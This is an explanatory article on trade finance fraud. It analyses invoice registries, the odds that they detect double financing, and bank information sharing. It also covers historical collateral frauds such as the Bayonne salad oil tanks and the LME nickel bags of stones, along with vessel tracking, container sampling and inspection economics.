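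In July 2026 the platforms financed 170,263 invoices or batches of invoices, worth 363 billion rupees (very roughly US$4 billion), according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Entity-wise TReDS Statistics* (2026). The average was about 2.1 million rupees, or US$24,000, so this market is very different from lending on shiploads of nickel. The platform with the most financiers had 83, but many financiers use several platforms, so adding up the platforms' totals would count some of them more than once.

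Neither these statistics nor MonetaGo's announcement includes a count of duplicates. Sellers uploaded 9,611 more items in July than financiers funded, but this gap does not measure fraud, since an invoice can go unfunded if nobody bids for it. MonetaGo had processed 2.5 million transactions by April 2022, which shows that the system can handle the volume but not how often it found duplicates.

MonetaGo's service has been available worldwide through Swift since October 2022. Swift has more than 11,000 members that could use it (Methri, 2022, *SWIFT partners with MonetaGo to curb trade finance fraud*), but the number that actually use it does not seem to be public. A similar registry called Haifin has operated in the United Arab Emirates since 2021. Global Trade Review's *Invoice registries key to fighting ‘damaging’ trade finance fraud, ITFA says* also mentions projects in Italy, Spain, Thailand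 and Turkey. In the same article, MonetaGo's chief executive, Neil Shonhard, says that "we've never not found fraud" in any country. He may well be right, but knowing how much fraud the company has found would help lenders more.

### How many lenders have to take part

A registry can expose a double financing only if both loans are in it. Suppose half of all lenders take part, and a borrower picks two lenders at random to finance the same invoice. The chance that both take part is about a quarter (½ × ½). About three-quarters of the time, at least one loan is missing, so the registry cannot detect the duplicate.

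Members may not submit every loan, which further reduces the chance that both loans are in the registry. If a share *m* of lenders take part and they submit a share *s* of their loans, that chance is roughly (*m* × *s*)².

| Lenders taking part | Loans they submit | Chance that both loans are in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 50% | 100% | 25% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 100% | 90% |

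Double financing is easier to catch when the borrower uses more lenders or repeats the fraud. If a borrower sells the same invoice to three random lenders instead of two, and half of all lenders belong to the registry and submit every invoice they finance, the chance that at least two of the three are members is 50%. A borrower who repeats the two-lender fraud five times with different lenders has about a 76% chance of being caught at least once. Even a registry with partial coverage might therefore have caused problems for a company like Hin Leong, which constantly needed new money.

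But borrowers can choose their lenders deliberately. Singapore's list of participants is public, and a fraudster needs only one lender outside it to avoid a match. The 25% figure is therefore optimistic when a borrower knows about the registry and can find a willing lender outside it.

### Two invoices for one sale

Banks' membership in a registry would not matter much if a borrower could make two invoices for the same sale look unrelated. For example, an ore trader might make one sale to a steel mill but send two banks different invoices for it.

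| Field | Invoice sent to the first bank | Invoice sent to the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Seller and buyer | Ore trader, steel mill | Ore trader, steel mill |
| Invoice number | 1047 | 1052 |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |
| Amount | US$5,000,000 | US$5,012,500 |

A person who saw both invoices would want an explanation for their resemblance. Exact matching on the hashes doesn't detect it, because changing a single digit produces a completely different hash, the same property that hides the customer's data.

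The registry can look for partial matches by asking banks to hash several smaller groups of fields. A hash of the seller, the buyer and the month would catch this pair, but it would also flag an honest trader that sends the same mill a cargo every week. Adding the amount would reduce the false alarms, but the fraudster could then avoid a match by changing the amount, as in the table.

Anyone with a PDF editor could already change an invoice number in a minute. Generative AI also makes it easy to keep the rest of the file consistent, so a fraudster can now change every field the registry compares. Better matching rules require more changes, but each change takes very little effort.

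The solution is to match on an identifier that the borrower cannot choose, and to check it with whoever assigned it. The check is essential because a borrower can print any number on a page. For goods at sea, the identifier could be the number the shipping line gave the bill of lading. Matching on that number would also catch fraud in which one of the line's own agents, such as Techies Logistics, printed two bills with the same number, if both reached the registry.

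Singapore added a check of this kind in February 2025. A bank submits details from a bill of lading, and the registry passes the request through a data exchange to the shipping line, which returns its own record. Before this, banks called or emailed the carriers. One shipping line, Ocean Network Express, took part at launch, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bill of Lading Genuineness Check Launched to Strengthen Trade Finance Risk Mitigation*. The aim is for 70% of the registry's banks to use the check as one of several. The check covers bills from participating ocean carriers, so a house bill from a small freight company would presumably not be covered.

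An invoice is more difficult because the seller normally chooses the number. The buyer would have to supply the identifier, perhaps a number its accounts department creates when approving the invoice. India's platforms have an advantage because buyers are registered on them too. For an iron ore trader selling to Glencore, the registry would need a connection to Glencore, and at that point the lender might as well ask Glencore whether it owes the money.

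Matching also cannot detect an invented sale that the borrower has financed only once. Tan reports that lawyers and others in the industry consider this a bigger problem than double financing. For example, HSBC would have found no match for Hin Leong's two fictitious sales in any registry, as long as Hin Leong had not offered them to anyone else.

### Why lenders hold back

Banks owe their customers confidentiality, and the trade finance association ITFA lists privacy rules among the main barriers to comparing data across borders. Hashing reduces much of this concern, and Singapore's registry accepts data only about corporate customers. But a bank that receives an alert still learns that another lender has seen the trade, which is itself information about the customer. A bank can ask for the borrower's consent in the loan agreement, and has good reason to ask why if the borrower refuses.

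ITFA's paper also raises a concern about competition law. Lenders that exchanged their customers' names and interest rates could use them to fix prices, which is illegal. A comparison registry only has to report whether two hashes match, so it does not need interest rates or credit limits. Commercial rivalry may be the bigger obstacle, because a bank does not want other banks to notice a profitable customer. India's platforms compete directly for the same invoices and still agreed to compare them, so this obstacle can evidently be overcome.

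False matches are a more serious problem for commodities than for ordinary invoices. In a chain of oil sales, each buyer's bank may legitimately finance a purchase of the same cargo, so a search on the bill of lading number would flag every honest chain. Two banks may also have agreed to finance half of an invoice each, or the borrower may have applied to both and accepted only one offer. The registry can reduce these alerts by recording whether a bank has paid, how much, and whether the borrower has repaid it. A person must investigate the rest. An investigation costs little compared with a US$5 million loan, but if a bank skips it and treats every alert as proof of fraud, an honest trader could lose its credit.

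The gaps in the earlier calculation exist because membership is voluntary. A regulator could require lenders to join and to submit every loan above a low minimum, but the rule would not apply to lenders outside its authority, and a trader in Singapore can borrow in London, Dubai or Hong Kong. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Trade Finance Registry* describes links to foreign systems as a future improvement, and Muthukrishnan says talks with banks and regulators in the region are going well.

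Linked registries have to use the same fields, formats and secret key, if there is one. If Singapore writes a date as 20260303 before hashing it and another country writes 03032026, the same invoice will produce two unrelated hashes. Shonhard argues that building 15 registries to 15 standards could make fraud worse, and recommends the standard that MonetaGo developed with Swift. His company would benefit from that, and it also co-chaired the group that wrote ITFA's paper. But he is right that registries need a common standard, whichever one the lenders adopt.

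### Would a warning have helped Mizuho?

Intesa, Mizuho and Deutsche Bank were all listed as participants when Singapore's registry launched. It is not public whether any of them submitted Radiant World's invoices. Even if they did, the registry may have had no duplicates to match, because the lenders' main complaint is that the buyers had no record of the invoices, not that Radiant World sold the same ones twice. Radiant World denies wrongdoing.

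A warning about the customer would have been more useful. Mizuho signed its agreement five weeks after Intesa went to the police. If Mizuho had known that buyers were denying invoices financed by another bank, it would probably have contacted Glencore before paying US$95.5 million. Deutsche Bank, which had been financing Radiant World's receivables since 2021, might also have started asking questions before the end of July.

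Singapore already has a system for such warnings, called COSMIC. Since April 2024 it has let banks share information about customers who show signs of financial crime, including misuse of trade finance. *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) lists six participating banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citibank and HSBC. Neither Intesa nor Mizuho was among them, so COSMIC could not have carried the warning from one to the other. Its main purpose is to stop money laundering, and a suspected fraud against a lender may not qualify.

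The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, plans to extend COSMIC to more banks and more kinds of crime within two years, according to Fintech News Singapore. Information from COSMIC has already led banks to report more suspicious transactions and close a "significant number" of accounts, though these results also come without figures.

Banks need more legal protection to share suspicions than to compare hashes, because sharing suspicions involves naming the customer. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets Amendment Act 2023* explains that Singapore's law sets objective thresholds for sharing and protects the confidentiality of what banks share. Without such a law, a bank in Intesa's position risks breaching its duty to the customer, and rules against tipping off suspects can prevent it from mentioning a police report.

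A bank that suspects a borrower is insolvent may also have a selfish reason to keep quiet, since its best hope of repayment may be another lender's money. I have seen no sign that Intesa reasoned this way, but the incentive is a problem for any voluntary system. COSMIC began as one, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* describes a plan to make some of the sharing compulsory later.

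The main argument against warnings is that some will be wrong, but the cost of a wrong warning depends on how the other lenders respond. If Mizuho had responded by delaying its payment for a week while it contacted Glencore, it would have cost about US$110,000 in interest at 6% a year. Even if nine in ten such warnings were false, ten delays would cost US$1.1 million and could prevent a loss of US$95.5 million.

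A false warning could ruin an honest trader if every bank withdrew its credit, because commodity traders depend on short-term loans. MAS says it is weighing wider sharing against the risk of such an overreaction. One compromise would be to share a single fact, such as that several buyers have denied a named seller's invoices, and let each lender check with the buyers on the invoices it finances.

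## Checking the goods instead of the documents

Even if lenders compared all their loans with one another and carriers signed every bill of lading, a bank could still finance 10,000 tonnes of copper that was really gravel. Only examining the goods can establish whether a document describes them accurately. In two cases 60 years apart, warehouses issued genuine receipts for goods that were not there.

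### Water in the tanks, 1963

Tino De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining, which exported soybean and cottonseed oil from Bayonne, New Jersey. Time's June 1965 profile, *Crime*, describes how he borrowed against the contents of 139 leased tanks. A subsidiary of American Express issued the receipts, and its name reassured lenders. Foerster (2024) quotes one lender as saying, "We didn't deal with this Tino character. We dealt with American Express."

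The tanks were a field warehouse, where a warehouse company stores goods on the borrower's premises. Broude (1968) explains in *The Emerging Pattern of Field Warehouse Litigation* that such companies would rent part of the site for a nominal sum, fence it off and put up signs. The manager was formally the warehouse company's employee but was usually the borrower's stock clerk "on leave".

At Bayonne, an inspector often stood on the ground while one of De Angelis's men climbed a tank, lowered a weighted tape and shouted down that the tank was 90% full. Some tanks held water under a thin layer of oil, and many were empty. Pipes connected the tanks, so De Angelis's staff could pump the same oil from one to another.

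In June 1960 an anonymous caller told the subsidiary's chief executive that the tanks held water. According to Foerster, the caller explained that the measuring weight dropped into a metal chamber full of oil, surrounded by water. Surprise inspectors found every opening welded shut except the measuring hatch, and found water in the five tanks they managed to check. When they came back after the weekend, the other tanks seemed fine. A report attributed the water to broken steam pipes, and business continued for three more years.

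A fall in oil prices exposed the fraud. De Angelis had bet heavily on a rise, and Allied went bankrupt in November 1963. Its creditors held receipts for 1.8 billion pounds of oil (about 816,000 tonnes) but found barely 100 million pounds, a shortage that Time valued at US$130 million. Seawater ran from the open tap of one tank for 12 days. De Angelis had forged some of the later receipts, so failed inspections do not explain the whole shortage.

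Lenders could have detected the fraud without opening a tank. At one point De Angelis had borrowed against three times as much oil as the tanks could hold, but his creditors never compared their receipts.

### Stones in the bags, 2023

The London Metal Exchange keeps an electronic record of who owns each warrant, a document of title to a particular lot of metal in an approved warehouse. On 17 March 2023 the exchange cancelled nine nickel warrants, or 0.14% of its live nickel stock, according to its notice *Invalidation of Nine Nickel Warrants and Asian Hours Nickel Trading Postponement* (2023). The warrants were for 54 tonnes of nickel, worth roughly US$1.3 million at the time. Kitco's *Nickel that failed LME standards was found in Access World warehouses* (2023) reports that the bags covered by the warrants were in Rotterdam, belonged to JPMorgan and contained stones.

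Trafigura and another trader, Stratton Metals, had bought other bags from the same warehouse. On delivery, the weights did not match the paperwork and the bags held stones, according to *JPMorgan’s mystery ‘nickel’ rocks* on the news site Mining.com. A search of the rest of the warehouse then found JPMorgan's bags of stones.

The exchange's ownership record had worked as designed. It named one owner for each warrant, and there is no sign that anyone forged a warrant or pledged one twice. But the record relied on the warehouse's account of what was in the bags.

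Fastmarkets' *Access World and the non-nickel stones* explains that either the warehouse received stones and failed to weigh them properly, or somebody later stole the nickel and replaced it with stones. Proper weighing on arrival would have prevented only the first.

The exchange asked its warehouses to inspect all their bagged nickel. They finished within six days and found nothing else wrong, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Completion of Nickel Warrant Checks and Confirmation of Asian Hours Nickel Trading* (2023). The exchange added that its other metals are less exposed because they are stored in plain view. This speed suggests that a full inspection is practical when one organisation can order it and the goods are already in a warehouse.

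A visit can also reveal that the goods have moved. In January 2023 the exchange's staff visited another Rotterdam warehouse and found that the nickel backing three warrants had gone to an unapproved building, though the ownership system still listed the metal. The exchange fined the operator £250,000, according to FX News Group's *LME imposes £250k fine on Pac Global Services Spain*.

### What each check can establish

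| Check | What it can establish | How a fraudster can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and assay (laboratory analysis) | What the sampled material is made of | Steer the sampler to good material, or swap the sample |
| Weighing | How much the goods weigh | Load something cheaper to the same weight |
| Seal | Whether anyone has opened the doors since the sealing | Seal the wrong goods inside, or fit a copy of the seal |
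| Collateral manager | What enters and leaves the store | Bribe the manager's staff, or supply them |
| Sensor | One measurement, such as the level in a tank | Fill the tank with water |
| Satellite image | Whether a ship or stockpile is where the documents put it | Use a real ship or stockpile with the wrong contents |
| Vessel tracking | The route a ship reports | Broadcast a false position |

Weighing is quick, but it detects substitution better in a bag than in a shipping container. Stone is about a third as dense as nickel, so a bag of stones will generally be too light unless it is too big. A container holds 33 cubic metres, of which 25 tonnes of nickel fills less than 3, and 25 tonnes of stainless steel fills only slightly more. Trafigura's unopened containers could therefore have had exactly the right weight. Telling steel from nickel requires an assay, or at least a handheld X-ray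 analyser, which tests only the surface.

Under a collateral management agreement, a firm called a collateral manager takes custody of stored goods for a lender and releases them only on the lender's instructions. Under a cheaper stock monitoring agreement, it counts the goods and reports on them but does not control access to them. Either is better than a single inspection, because goods can disappear the day after they are inspected. *LME rocked by new nickel scandal after finding bags of stones* cites a Bloomberg report that in 2018 the Russian bank Sberbank found that containers in Rotterdam that should have held nickel it had financed were empty. A collateral manager offers less protection if it hires the borrower's staff, as happened at the field warehouse at Bayonne.

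None of these checks shows who owns the goods, and a silo may hold several owners' grain mixed together. *Quadra Commodities S.A. v XL Insurance Company SE* (Butcher, 2022) describes a dispute that followed a fraud in Ukrainian grain. The trading company Quadra had paid against a receipt for 5,000 tonnes of corn. The receipt stated that it was the only one for those goods, which no surveyor could have confirmed by measuring the corn.

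### Following the ship

Large ships broadcast their identity and satellite-navigation position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Receivers on shore and in orbit collect the signals, so a bank can check whether a tanker was in port on the date given in its bill of lading. This is useful against what Global Trade Review's *Ghosts and zombies* calls "phantom shipping", in which the voyage never took place.

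AIS was built to prevent collisions, and it does little to verify what each ship sends. A crew can switch the transmitter off, feed it false coordinates so that the ship appears to be at anchor while it loads somewhere else, or enter another ship's identity. UK Finance cites the *Skipper*, a sanctioned tanker whose AIS data was manipulated while it carried two million barrels of Venezuelan crude.

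Jamming or fake navigation signals from outside a ship can also make its reported position wrong, so a false position does not prove that the crew is dishonest. India Shipping News' *Beyond KYC*, which promotes a vessel-tracking product, puts the number of ships affected in the first three quarters of 2025 at more than 24,000. Trade Treasury Payments' *Shipping data is becoming harder to trust* reports that honest detours around the Cape of Good Hope, which add 10 to 14 days, also disrupt the patterns banks use to spot suspicious voyages.

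Radar satellites can help check a ship's reported position, since they detect its hull whether or not it is transmitting. If AIS shows a tanker at anchor but the radar image shows empty water there, the AIS position is false. Neither AIS nor radar shows what is in the tanks.

ICC's *Financial crime risk controls* (2026), a guide to vessel checking published in July, recommends concentrating checks on riskier cargoes and routes. According to an ICC commentary, the bank first checks the ship using the documents it already has, then investigates further, perhaps with outside tracking data, if it finds defined warning signs. The guide also recommends that every bill of lading carry the ship's IMO number, an identifier that stays the same when the ship changes its name.

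The approach makes sense for sanctions, which are the guide's main concern, and the number would make it easier to look up a ship. The approach is less useful against a false description of the goods. The commentary notes that analysing a ship's behaviour may be worthwhile for oil but has little relevance to ordinary containers. Prateek Gupta's steel travelled in ordinary containers on ships that really sailed. A bank that followed the guide could reasonably have decided that his cargoes needed no further investigation, unless it treated nickel itself as a risk.

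### Opening 20 containers

Suppose the 10,000 tonnes of copper travel in 400 containers and 40 of them, or 10%, hold something worthless. The missing copper is worth US$9 million, the entire difference between the US$90 million value of the full cargo and the US$81 million loan against it. The bank opens 20 containers chosen at random.

Each container has a 90% chance of being good, so the chance that all 20 are good is about 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The bank therefore has about an 88% chance of finding at least one bad container. In general, if a share *p* of the containers is bad and the bank opens *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

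*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Containers opened | 1% bad | 10% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 44 | 36% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The formula is slightly inaccurate for a small consignment, but it shows that a modest sample catches large frauds and often misses small ones. If every container held steel, opening one would be enough to detect the fraud. But finding 20 good containers would not prove that the rest are good, because if 14% of the containers were bad, the bank would still have about a 5% chance of drawing 20 good ones.

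The calculation assumes that a bad container is as likely to be opened as a good one, so it fails if the borrower chooses which containers to open. A borrower who knows which 360 are good can offer 20 of those, and the chance of detection falls from 88% to zero. It stays at zero if the borrower offers 200 good ones. Putting the good containers at the front of the stack may have the same effect if the inspector opens whatever is easiest to reach.

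A lender should therefore draw the numbers itself from the full list and give them to the inspector at the last moment. The length of the inspection also matters, because the weekend break at Bayonne would have given De Angelis's staff time to pump oil into the tanks the inspectors had not yet checked.

### When the inspection is only a document

A bank that sends nobody to the port learns the result of an inspection from a certificate, often with photographs, and a fraudster can forge both. In one case TT Club described, the papers included a surveyor's report on scrap metal that did not exist. An image generator can now supply matching photographs of an open container with the right number on its door. Asking the inspector to photograph a code word beside the metal does little to prevent this, because the generator can add the code word too.

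To be sure that a real inspector went, the bank should appoint the inspection firm itself, receive the report directly and confirm it by calling a number from its own records. Even a genuine certificate can be wrong if the inspector depends on the seller. In the New York Supreme Court case *Plata American Trading, Inc., and Nordhandel Gesellschaft Ruecker-Giehr & Co. v. Lancashire* (1957), the supplier of a tallow cargo had hired and paid the inspector, who certified the wrong quantity. Three of Quadra's later grain contracts still accepted a quality certificate from the storage terminal's own laboratory or from an approved surveyor that the seller chose and paid.

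### Who pays for the inspection and who pays for a mistake

Suppose that opening a container costs US$500 and that the inspection delays the copper by a day. Opening twenty containers would cost US$10,000, and the delay would cost US$15,000 in interest. If the bank earns half a percentage point more than it pays for its own funds, it makes about US$101,000 on the US$81 million loan over three months. The inspection would cost a quarter of that.

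Inspecting each cargo would be worthwhile for a bank if more than about 1 in 3,200 were completely fake, assuming the bank would lose the whole loan on a fake one. But inspection adds a cost to every deal, and the benefit may not appear for years. A borrower who dislikes the delay can also go to a less careful bank. The problem is worse when a cargo is resold quickly, because each new buyer has to pay for another inspection or trust the first buyer's certificate.

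Inspectors usually have little money at stake because their standard terms often cap their liability at a multiple of the fee. With a cap of ten times a US$10,000 fee, the bank could recover US$100,000, or about 0.1% of its loan. The cap also keeps inspections affordable. If 1 inspection in 1,000 missed a fraud of this size, an inspector with unlimited liability would have to charge another US$81,000 per inspection to cover the expected losses.

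A warehouse that issues a receipt may owe much more. Procter & Gamble had sent 151 tank cars of soybean oil to Bayonne. Van Voorhis (1965), in *Procter & Gamble Distributing Co. v. Lawrence American Field Warehousing Corp*, held the warehouse company to its receipts and monthly statements and awarded the oil's full value, just over US$1 million, but the company was bankrupt. American Express eventually paid the creditors of its warehousing business US$60 million, although Foerster thinks it was probably not legally responsible for the subsidiary's debts. American Express depended on banks to sell its travellers' cheques and could not risk alienating them.

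From the start, the subsidiary had a reason not to inspect strictly. In the late 1950s it had 500 accounts, but all its profit came from two of De Angelis's companies, and a strict inspection could have driven him away.

Insurance often does not cover goods that never existed. The metals trader Engelhart paid for 1,968 tonnes of copper ingots in 102 containers. Some of the containers leaked on the way to China, and when opened they contained slag, according to *No coverage under all risks marine policy*. An earlier shipment of 7,000 tonnes had arrived without trouble, according to *Engelhart CTP (US) LLC v Lloyd's Syndicate 1221* (Lloyd's Insurance Law Reporter, 2018). The English High Court held that Engelhart's "all risks" policy did not cover the loss, because it insured against physical loss and there had been no copper to lose. A lender that doesn't check the goods may therefore have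 neither security nor insurance.

Some insurers offer more cover for goods that are more closely supervised. Quadra's policy covered misappropriation of stored goods only if a reputable surveyor supervised or audited them. The limit for a loss was US$4 million with monthly audits and US$10 million with a collateral management or similar agreement. The extra US$6 million is a good reason to pay for closer supervision of a small stock of grain. For the US$90 million of copper, even the higher limit would leave at least US$80 million uninsured against misappropriation.
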